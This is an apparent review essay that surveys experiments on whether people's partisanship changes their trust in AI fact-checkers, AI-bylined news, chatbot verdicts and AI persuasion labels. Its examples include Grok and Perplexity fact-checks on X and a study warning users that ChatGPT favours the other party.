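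In an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, 645 US participants read a social media post with misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, and then a message that corrected it. The message was labelled as coming from human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. Partisans rated corrections as less credible when they cleared the other party of a false charge. The AI and crowd labels significantly reduced this bias, but it remained evident when the label mentioned experts, with or without an AI.

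Average credibility ratings differed little between the sources: 3.89 for the AI, 3.86 for the experts, 3.84 for the experts with an AI and 3.66 for the crowd. Only the difference between the AI and the crowd was statistically reliable. These averages do not support the Institute's claim that human experts are the most trustworthy source overall.

The crowd label also reduced the partisan gap, so the gap can shrink without people believing that a machine is objective. People may instead suspect experts of taking sides, which would also explain why the bias persisted when experts worked with the AI. But in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) showed 480 people fact-checks on health and social topics and found that a human–AI label raised the checks' perceived quality. An AI label lowered it, though it made people think more of machine objectivity. An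 organisation that adds human experts to its AI checker may therefore gain a reputation for quality but lose some of its appeal across party lines.

Two related experiments found the same pattern. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, tested corrections about COVID-19 and found less motivated reasoning when the source was an AI or a consensus of users than when it was human experts. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, tested fact-checks about climate change and nuclear energy. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false Twitter post that attacked one of the parties, for example for hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. They then read a fact-check that refuted the post, citing either human scientists or an AI. Party loyalty affected the credibility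 and acceptance of the fact-check less when the source was an AI. The teams overlap, however, since Chung also worked on the earlier experiment and Moon worked on both of these.

Other researchers have found less benefit from an AI label. In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026), 526 people saw political influencers attack news organisations and then read a fact-check. The fact-check was no more effective when labelled as AI than when labelled as human, even among people who strongly believed in the machine heuristic. Explaining how the check was done narrowed the partisan gap in how credible people found the fact-checker. Newspapers might therefore gain more from explaining how they check facts than from having AI check them.

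Labelling a verdict as AI-generated does not eliminate the partisan gap either. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026), all 682 participants received verdicts from an AI, and their opinions of the verdict still depended on whether the false story had suited their side. When the AI debunked a story that favoured the participant's party, the correction worked better if it cited a source from that party. A comparison between an AI and a human judge can therefore also involve the people the AI cites, because a chatbot that quotes a Republican senator gains some of his credibility with Republicans.

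Even a human fact-checker with no party label may not seem neutral, and Democrats and Republicans may imagine different people in that role. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 participants. Fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones even when they knew AI had been involved. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew about the AI.

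But a study of 370 social media users in the US and UK found that AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both, and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation (University of Colorado Boulder, *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, 2026). The two findings are compatible, because a conservative may consider the AI fairer without finding it more persuasive.

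### News stories and the hostile media effect

A Democrat and a Republican can read the same balanced news report and each conclude it is biased against their side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In a relative version of the effect, the story really is slanted, and both readers may notice, but the reader whose side it disfavors sees more slant. If readers believe a machine has no side, an AI byline should weaken both effects.

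*The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) cites support for this idea from Cloudy, Banks and Bowman, who showed people with firm views on abortion a news story about it. Attributing the story to an AI journalist activated the machine heuristic, which made the story seem less hostile. The effect was stronger among people with more extreme attitudes, who have the most reason to suspect a human reporter.

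*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) found that people considered AI journalists less biased than human ones, but trusted the human journalists more and had more positive attitudes towards them. Anna might likewise believe that a chatbot isn't trying to mislead her about the minimum wage, yet trust the reporter more because he can phone an employer and ask about layoffs.

Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, did not even find that an algorithm's news seemed less biased to partisans. In January 2021, 511 Americans each read 15 headlines about Donald Trump, five against him, five neutral and five in his favour. The byline named a staff reporter, "an automated journalism algorithm" or both. Participants rated the slant of each headline from −5 (strongly against Trump) to +5 (strongly in his favour). Trump's opponents always rated the headlines as kinder to him than his supporters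 did. The distance between the two groups' average ratings shows how strongly they disagreed:

| Headlines | Algorithm | Algorithm and reporter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| In Trump's favour | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The disagreement was smallest for the human reporter in every row, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts, though these differences between bylines could be due to chance. People also considered human authors more credible in general (4.19 on a seven-point scale) than algorithms (3.75). The test was far from ideal, because it used variants of real headlines written by a language system, and some were hardly grammatical, such as "Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of The Union Ratings". The sample also had 336 opponents of Trump and only 148 supporters.

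In more recent studies, the byline made little difference. Waddell had 820 people read a news story attributed to a human or an AI, on either a polarising topic or one that was mostly data. He pointed out the author to some participants beforehand, in case earlier studies had found no effect because readers had missed the byline. Nine of his eleven measures showed no reliable difference. On the other two, participants rated the story attributed to a human as more authentic and more trustworthy. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) had 233 people rate a short tweet from a human journalist or an AI news bot. They found no overall difference in credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. In an analysis they added afterwards, they found a difference only among people who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic.

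### AI news against Fox News and MSNBC

The strongest evidence against AI as a neutral alternative comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options that combine several features at random. This random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, used this method with 2,011 Americans in September 2024. Each participant saw five pairs of realistic Facebook posts with news headlines. The posts varied in five ways:

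- The outlet was Fox News, which leans Republican, MSNBC, which leans Democratic, the more neutral CBS News, or an invented outlet called "AI News".
- The author was a human journalist, an AI or unnamed.
- The headline favoured Republicans, Democrats or neither side.
- The topic was abortion, immigration, veterans or infrastructure.
- The numbers of likes, comments and shares were low, medium or high.

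Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. A participant might have to choose between an MSNBC post by a human about immigration and an AI News post about veterans. Because the posts differ in several ways, a single choice can't isolate the effect of the outlet, but the experiment included 20,110 posts, enough to estimate that effect while holding the other features constant.

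| Outlet | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Other side's | 40% | 42% |

Participants had to choose one post from every pair, so an outlet with no advantage would be chosen about half the time, and the 41% is not the share of Americans who trust AI news. AI News did about as badly on trust as the other side's channel, and its small lead in reading could be chance. It lost to CBS News, a fairly neutral human outlet, as well as to the like-minded one.

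The table overstates the advantage of the like-minded outlet's name. To keep the posts plausible, the researchers never paired Fox News or MSNBC with a headline that favoured the opposing party, and they never gave AI News a human author. With the other features held constant, a like-minded outlet led AI News in trust by 15 percentage points, compared with 23 in the table. Separately from the outlet's name, posts with a human author were 11 points more likely to win on trust than posts with an AI author.

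The researchers found the same pattern for abortion and immigration as for veterans and infrastructure. They had expected AI News to do better against the other side's channel on polarising topics, where neutrality should be most valuable. Even people who generally trusted AI rated AI News no better than the other side's channel.

### Why the experiments disagree

Participants in the source-selection preprint preferred an AI to their own side, while those in the conjoint experiment strongly preferred their own side. Differences in design might explain the contradiction.

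| Experiment | Human comparator | What people judged | Measure | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, Study 2 | Allies and opponents of equal competence | Whom to consult on political facts | Choice | Preferred to both |
| Chung's experiment, from the Institute for Public Relations | Experts with no party label | A correction | Rating | Smaller partisan gap, similar average |
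| *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* | Human journalists | A news story | Rating | Less biased but less trusted |
| Jia and Liu | A reporter with no party label | Headlines | Rating | Less credible, with no smaller divide |
| Zoizner and colleagues | Well-known partisan and neutral outlets | Headlines | Choice | Level with the other side's outlet |

The difference between forced choices and ratings cannot explain the contradiction. The most and least favourable results in the table both come from forced choices, and the ratings also conflict with each other. Forced choices might still exaggerate preferences that would look weak in ratings.

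The difference between a verdict and a news story explains more. A fact-checker answers a narrow question about somebody else's claim, and readers may worry mainly about bias. A reporter must also find witnesses, judge their honesty and decide what matters, and readers may doubt that a machine can do this. Qin and colleagues' framework would predict this difference, because it holds that people prefer AI only where it seems more capable. Readers may also want human judgment in some fact-checks, since participants in the study that McVerry describes trusted humans more to piece together evidence. Not all the results fit this explanation, however. Cloudy and colleagues found an advantage for AI in a news story, and the study of influencers' attacks on journalism found no advantage for AI in fact-checks.

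AI News did no better than Fox News or MSNBC, whichever was on the other side from the participant, although both are openly partisan. This counts against a third possibility, that AI does well only against a named partisan because an unlabelled human does not remind people of politics. What participants knew about competence may matter more. Those in the preprint recognised that the AI and the partisans were equally good at the task, which left party as the main reason to prefer one over another. Those in the conjoint experiment were not told that the sources were equally accurate. They had probably heard of Fox News and MSNBC for years, while AI News was unknown to them and, they read, published stories "without any human intervention". Doubts about its accuracy could have cancelled any advantage it had from seeming neutral. Zoizner and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot identify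 the reason, but mention fears of inaccuracy and manipulation as possible ones.

Researchers could test this by having some posts in the conjoint experiment report how often independent reviewers had found errors in the outlet's work. If AI News overtook the other side's channel when their records were equally good, doubts about competence were probably holding it back. If it still won only 41% of its pairings, people would be objecting to machine-made news itself. Adding a nonpartisan human expert to the preprint's task would show whether people who turn to an AI want a machine or just someone who belongs to neither party.

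## Checking whose side the verdict and the machine seem to take

Anna wants a $15 minimum wage. She asks a chatbot whether earlier increases led to job losses, and it answers that some of them did. She may accept this unwelcome answer because she thinks the chatbot has no stake in the argument. A week later she reads that the head of the company that makes it gave a million dollars to a fund for the other party's president. The chatbot's answers haven't changed, but she may start to dispute them.

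Anna's belief that the chatbot is neutral can therefore break down in two ways. She may reject a verdict because it goes against her side, even though the machine has no known politics. Or she may decide the machine is partisan and doubt all its answers, including ones she would have liked. Most experiments with AI labels tested only how people respond to an unwelcome verdict, because their "AI" had no maker, name or reputation. Their favorable results for AI may depend on that lack of identity. If people accept unwelcome verdicts because they think a machine has no party, they should become less willing to accept them once they think it is partisan.

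### Verdicts that suit one side

In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) registered their predictions in advance and ran three studies with 804 people. Participants read about a reliable AI system that a bank or court used to find unusual patterns in its officials' decisions. Some of its verdicts suited liberals, such as flagging the loan manager mentioned earlier, who rejected unusually many same-sex couples. Others suited conservatives, such as flagging a judge who sided unusually often with environmental claims against companies. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether someone should investigate the official, whether they trusted the AI's judgment and whether the AI was being fair. In the third study, an investigation had already begun, so participants instead rated whether to suspend the official until it ended.

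The table shows how strongly the ratings depended on whether the verdict matched the participant's politics. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to rule out zero.

| Study | Willingness to act | Trust in the AI | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (201 people) | 0.31 | 0.13* | 0.14* |
| 2 (301 people) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 (302 people), LGBTQ+ rights | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.18 for using an AI, 0.13 for its verdict |
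| 3 (same people), environment | 0.29 | 0.04* | 0.16 for using an AI, 0.12 for its verdict |

The 0.20 for trust in Study 2 means that for each standard deviation further right a participant was, their trust in conservative verdicts relative to liberal ones was 0.20 standard deviations higher. Study 3 used support for LGBTQ+ rights or the environment instead of general political position.

Liu and Moore had predicted that conservatives would respond more strongly to a matching verdict, but in the first two studies liberals did. For trust, this difference may largely reflect who took part. The estimates from Study 2 give this equation, in standard deviations:

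trust in a conservative verdict − trust in a liberal verdict = −0.14 + 0.20 × political position

Position is measured in standard deviations from the average participant, with positive values to the right. A liberal at 2 on the seven-point political scale has a position of about −1, so she trusts a conservative verdict 0.34 standard deviations less than a liberal one, or about 0.3 points on the five-point trust scale. The average participant was left of centre, so someone with a position of 1 is at about 4.7 on the political scale, barely to the right of the midpoint of 4, and trusts the conservative verdict only 0.06 standard deviations more. A conservative at 6 is as far from the midpoint as the liberal at 2, and for him the equation gives a difference of 0.25 in favour of the conservative verdict. That is fairly close to the liberal's 0.34, but less certain, because fewer than one in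 five participants were right of the midpoint.

The sample's politics less easily explain the results for willingness to act. In Study 1, the same calculation puts the liberal 0.89 standard deviations less willing to act after a conservative verdict than after a liberal one, while the conservative at 6 is about equally willing after either. Perhaps conservatives also think someone should investigate a loan manager who turns away same-sex couples.

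In Study 3, participants with a more positive view of AI trusted its verdicts more, and this had a larger effect on trust than a matching verdict did. But their view of AI barely affected whether they wanted to suspend the official. So someone may trust the system and still be reluctant to act on a verdict they dislike.

People can trust a welcome verdict more without being biased, as Liu and Moore acknowledge. Suppose the bank's system flags 90% of prejudiced managers and 10% of fair ones. A reader who thinks 30% of managers are prejudiced should conclude that a flagged manager has a 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, chance of being prejudiced. For a reader who thinks 5% are prejudiced, the chance is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. Both readers reason correctly from the same alert but disagree because they started with different beliefs about managers.

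The studies had no human judge for comparison, so they can't show whether people would have been more partisan about a human auditor's verdict. The correction experiment by Chung and colleagues suggests they might have been, since the partisan gap was smaller under an AI label than under an expert label.

### Credibility scores from ChatGPT

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) provides further evidence that people across the political spectrum respond to an AI's verdicts. In the study, 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw labels from GroundNews, which classifies the political lean of news coverage. A third saw those labels reversed, and a control group saw neither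 assessments nor labels.

GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings when a headline matched the reader's politics, but readers discounted the labels when it didn't. The labels also worked less well on conservatives. Readers of all political groups responded fairly evenly to ChatGPT. They also accepted some unwelcome verdicts, rating headlines from their own side as much less accurate when ChatGPT called them inaccurate. Politics still had some influence, and liberals responded most strongly to negative assessments.

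The paper's title overstates the result. On average, GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. That average hides some of ChatGPT's influence, because its assessments raised some ratings and lowered others. The comparison is also uneven, because ChatGPT assessed whether a headline was accurate, while the GroundNews labels showed which side was covering it. Unsurprisingly, readers thought more about politics when they saw the GroundNews labels.

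### Warning people that the chatbot favours the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when people hear that the machine is partisan. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens.

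Participants first chose between the misconception and the economists' view, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence. Finally, participants answered the original question again, and the researchers scored anyone who had switched to the economists' view as 0 for agreement with the misconception.

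Before the chat, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of four screens:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A general warning said that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should not treat them as "definitive sources of truth" on contested issues.
- A light partisan warning said that the data used to train ChatGPT leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about progressive websites and academic sources, Democrats about cable news, X and conservative websites.
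- A strong partisan warning added facts about Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump.

Everything about Altman was true, and the photographs were real. The researchers could thus link the same company to either party without inventing anything.

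| Screen before the chat | Average fall in agreement with the misconception | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| Light partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The last figure is (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20, and the true loss plausibly lies between 16% and 40%. After a blank screen, 34.4% of participants gave up the misconception entirely or switched to the economists' side, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. People resisted when they heard that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, but the general warning that it might be biased in some unspecified way made almost no difference. A company could therefore display a standard notice that its chatbot makes mistakes without losing much influence, but the notice would not make users much more careful.

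The warning also reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the participant's party. Suppose a Republican supports rent control and ChatGPT argues against it. ChatGPT is defending a position common in her own party, but the results suggest that she will still be harder to persuade if she thinks it has a liberal bias. The researchers found no clear sign that the effect was limited to strong partisans, people who especially disliked the other party, or people who already distrusted AI.

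DiGiuseppe and Robison had considered two ways in which a warning could work. People might stop paying attention to a source they considered biased, or they might keep reading and argue back. To find out, the researchers had another language model compare the participants' messages in pairs and judge which person was more argumentative. A statistical model turned these comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings turn match results into a ranking:

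chance that A is judged more argumentative than B = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the two people's scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. After the strong warning, participants wrote more and were more argumentative, but showed little sign of having become more dismissive. As the theory of motivated reasoning predicts, they looked for objections to an unwelcome source's arguments.

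The strong warning also affected opinions beyond the conversation. Participants found ChatGPT less persuasive (d = −0.31), were less willing to let AI challenge their views again (−0.20), and gave less support to politicians using AI to research policy (−0.24). Their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, so their suspicion seems to have been mainly about political uses of AI. ChatGPT remained persuasive after either partisan warning, keeping almost three-quarters of its effect even after the strong one. The experiment did not include an economist described to participants as partisan, so it can't show whether such accusations do more damage to a machine than to a person.

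### Chatbots with a left-wing or right-wing slant

In another experiment, the chatbot's politics mattered much less. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. They restricted one to left-leaning news sites and told it to convey left-wing principles, and gave the other the equivalent right-wing setup. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite a professional fact-checker such as Snopes where possible.

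The 705 participants, all American adults, rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were false, and the set was balanced between the parties. In Study 1, 412 people checked four headlines with a left-leaning bot and four with a right-leaning one, and rated each headline again. In Study 2, 293 people chose one bot for all eight. Participants saw a list of the outlets each bot used, including The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Breitbart and Fox News for the right-leaning one. They were not told outright that the bots were partisan, but most correctly recognised each bot's politics.

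| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, Study 1 | Change in trust, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Both bots changed people's minds, whichever side they were on. The bot's perceived politics made a clear difference only in Study 1, and only when the headline was true and far from the participant's own politics. For example, when a bot confirms a true headline that flatters Republicans, a Democrat's trust in the headline rises less if she thinks the bot is far to her right than if she thinks it is closer to the centre.

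People also followed the bots when they were wrong. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People resisted more when a bot called a false headline true, but their trust still rose. Such mistakes were fairly rare. The left bot judged 88 to 91% of headlines correctly and the right bot 80 to 91%. A less accurate chatbot would mislead people more often. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which fact-checks from ChatGPT did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. According to He and colleagues, ChatGPT had recognised only 15% of the true headlines in that experiment as true.

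### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers report their results. For true headlines in Study 1, He and colleagues call the advantage of a like-minded bot negligible, with a Cliff's delta of 0.11. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen person in one group gained more trust than a randomly chosen person in the other, minus the chance of the reverse. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning made a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which would be a delta of about 0.13 if responses followed a bell curve. The two effects are therefore similar in size, although the first is called negligible and the second looks serious when expressed as 28% of all persuasion.

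This can't explain why the bot's politics made no difference for false headlines. What participants learned about the machine probably matters. Participants who read He and colleagues' list could work out that a bot would draw on Breitbart, but nobody told them that this might distort its answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read that ChatGPT might be biased against their own side's positions, so they had a reason to object before the conversation began.

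The tasks also differed. A headline makes a specific claim, and the bots linked to sources that participants could inspect. Whether tax cuts pay for themselves depends on a long chain of economic reasoning that few people can check during a short chat. In Antoniou's model, described earlier, people rely more on their beliefs about a source when an answer is hard to judge on its own, so a suspicion of bias should matter more for tax cuts than for a headline about yesterday's vote. Many participants in the headline study may also have had no firm opinion of a recent story, while everyone in the economics study had agreed at least moderately with the misconception that ChatGPT disputed.

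He and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot. They compared a left-wing bot with a right-wing one, so their comparison would miss any drop in trust that the lists of partisan outlets caused for both. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a control group that received no warning, but no group that was told ChatGPT favoured their own party. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people object to partisanship in general or only to bias towards the other party. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one chatbot check the same headlines for everyone and randomly tell people that it favours their party, the other party, or neither.

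### Differences between the parties

Conservatives seem slightly less positive about AI in general. In two of Liu and Moore's three studies, participants further to the right had a less favourable view of AI's benefits, but the correlations (−0.13 and −0.12) each explain less than 2% of the variation in those views. In the other study, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The parties differ more clearly over ChatGPT. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party. Most of the group had no strong opinion about its politics yet, although Trump had already issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Both partisan warnings raised the share who thought ChatGPT favoured the other side, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically reliable. The strong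 warning's effect on persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, but this could be chance.

Republicans may therefore be suspicious because of what they have heard so far, and Democrats could become suspicious too. DiGiuseppe and Robison point to growing political donations from AI companies and their executives, and to a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers.

These opinions concern ChatGPT, and people may judge an unnamed AI differently. Republicans in Chae and Tewksbury's experiments sometimes thought a fact-check was less biased if it involved AI. Republicans can prefer an AI to a fact-checker they suspect of being liberal and still think ChatGPT leans left, without contradicting themselves. A poll that asks only about "AI" would not show this difference.

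In an October 2026 Pew survey, only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for election information, according to a Ukrainian news article, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). The title, "Grok chooses Republicans, and OpenAI chooses Democrats", describes what the underlying models did when researchers forced them to recommend a candidate.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

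On the social network X, users can ask either Grok, a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company, or Perplexity to check a post by tagging the bot in a reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 fact-check requests in English to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events.

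People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and people who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in the study that let people choose a bot, where 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right one. In the source-selection preprint described earlier, people preferred an AI even to a member of their own party, but that AI had no politics. When people can see that each machine has a side, most seem to choose the one on their own side, at least when no neutral machine is available.

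However, people who call on Grok do not necessarily trust it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that 77% of users had called on it only once. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests for verification from early 2026. About a quarter were rhetorical or contained no real question, and some users tag the bot to mock the person who posted. Republicans may also use Grok more because they like Musk or spend more time in conversations where others use it.

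Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Grok's answers do not simply flatter its Republican users. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false in Wack and Warren's sample, it rated 51.4% true. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 what share of claims Grok calls true, the median answer was between 45 and 54%. The public thus had a fairly accurate idea of how often Grok confirms a claim, but this is little evidence of whether people think it favours one party.

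Measuring the bots' accuracy is harder because professional fact-checkers often disagree. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, not through X, agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not reliably different from the humans' own. A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found almost no gap between Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers (57.9%) and their agreement with each other (59.3%).

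The two bots' ratings also often differed. When both rated a post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time. If a Republican asks Grok about one of these posts and a Democrat asks Perplexity, about one time in seven one will be told it is true and the other that it is false, and each could then cite an AI verdict against the other.

These bots may also be replacing an arbiter that both sides share. In Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, users write notes and rate each other's. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than expected from earlier trends. Something else may have caused the decline, since the estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without Grok.

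Renault and colleagues also tested how much a bot's name matters in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by LLMs made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as studies have found for professional fact-checks. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity. This divide appeared without any warning about bias, presumably because many people already associated Grok with Musk and his politics. Users on X see Grok's name on every reply, so an experiment that labels its fact-checker only as "AI" leaves out the effect of this reputation.

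## Measuring what people do as well as what they say

Anna rates her support for raising the minimum wage to $15 at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot argues that the increase would cost some of the lowest-paid workers their jobs, and her support drops to 70. When a researcher then asks how much she trusts chatbots on economic policy, she answers 2 out of 7. Someone who saw only that answer would conclude that she rejects advice from machines, while someone who saw only her two support ratings would conclude that she accepts it.

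The questionnaire is about the source, but the ten-point change also depends on the argument, which Anna can judge for herself. A source effect is the difference the adviser's identity makes when the message stays the same, and a content effect is the difference the message makes when the adviser stays the same. Logg and colleagues gave both groups the same advice, so they measured a source effect.

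### Legal advice from a human and an AI

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, measured how much an adviser persuaded people and what those same people thought of the adviser. They wrote two dilemmas based on real court cases, about whether to grant a prisoner parole and whether to accept a defendant's insanity plea. In a pretest, average support for each decision was close to the middle of the scale.

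In the first study, 196 participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. The arguments moved their ratings by 5 to 9 points on average, and the AI persuaded them about as much as the human did. But they approved of the AI less. Approval in the parole case was 54.1 for the AI and 62.0 for the human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the insanity case it was 49.1 for the AI and 59.0 for the human.

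In the second study, 211 people each read one case, with the human and the AI arguing opposite sides. Anyone uneasy about the AI could now simply side with the human. Again the two advisers persuaded about equally, but people rated them very differently:

| Rating | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, parole case (0–100) | 62.1 | 50.6 |
| Approval, insanity case (0–100) | 68.7 | 45.4 |
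| Trust in competence and reliability (0–5) | 3.47 | 3.14 |
| Trust in integrity and goodwill (0–5) | 3.48 | 2.54 |

How far people moved was almost uncorrelated with how much they approved of the adviser or trusted it. People approved of the AI less, but this gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for trust in its integrity and goodwill, so people seem to have objected mainly to its moral qualities. Bigman and Gray's participants had similar doubts about machines that make moral decisions.

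Aydin and Malle suggest that people assess advice and adviser separately, so algorithm aversion and appreciation can occur together. They found aversion in the ratings but no difference in persuasion. If the AI had moved people by 9 points and the human by 7, with approval ratings unchanged from the study, a researcher who measured persuasion would have reported appreciation and one who measured approval would have reported aversion, and both would have been right about the same participants. This may explain some of the conflict between older papers, since Logg and colleagues measured how much people changed their estimates, while Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should decide at all.

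The finding of equal persuasion has limits. The researchers chose sample sizes that could detect moderate differences, so they could have missed a small one. In the second study, though, the results were about six times as likely if the adviser's identity had no effect on persuasion as if it had one. The arguments were also well made, and participants risked nothing by agreeing. With weaker arguments, people might have relied more on their opinion of the adviser.

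### The same message under different labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested authorship labels on messages about public policy. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

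Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but that difference could be due to chance. The increase with the AI label was almost exactly the same as with no label. The great majority of participants believed the label they saw. Republicans and Democrats responded alike, but older people were less persuaded when they thought an AI had written the message.

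The argument therefore accounted for most of the persuasion, but the experiment can't rule out an effect of the label. The human label's true advantage could plausibly be as large as 2.89 points, or 30% of the average change. That would be close to the 28% of its persuasive effect that ChatGPT lost in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment after a warning about its partisan bias.

The researchers also chose issues on which few people had firm views, to make persuasion easier to detect. On abortion or immigration, where motivated reasoning is more likely, an AI label might raise or lower an argument's persuasiveness more.

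Other studies have found a larger penalty for AI labels, but they often asked people to judge the message or its author. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author was less competent, but they were just as willing to use the advice.

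### Conspiracy theories

Much of the interest in AI persuasion goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person's reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

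The experiment could not show whether the evidence or the machine caused the effect, because people knew they were talking to an AI. They may have found its facts convincing, but they may also have thought it impartial or found it less embarrassing to back down in front of a machine. In *Just the facts*, the same team later tried eight versions of the experiment on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most versions.

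Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, then varied how they described the chatbot. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but some were told it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The label made no reliable difference, which suggests that the evidence caused these drops.

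The comparison was weaker than it sounds, because the word "expert" does not rule out a machine. At the end, only 45% of people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected it was an AI. The results were similar when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

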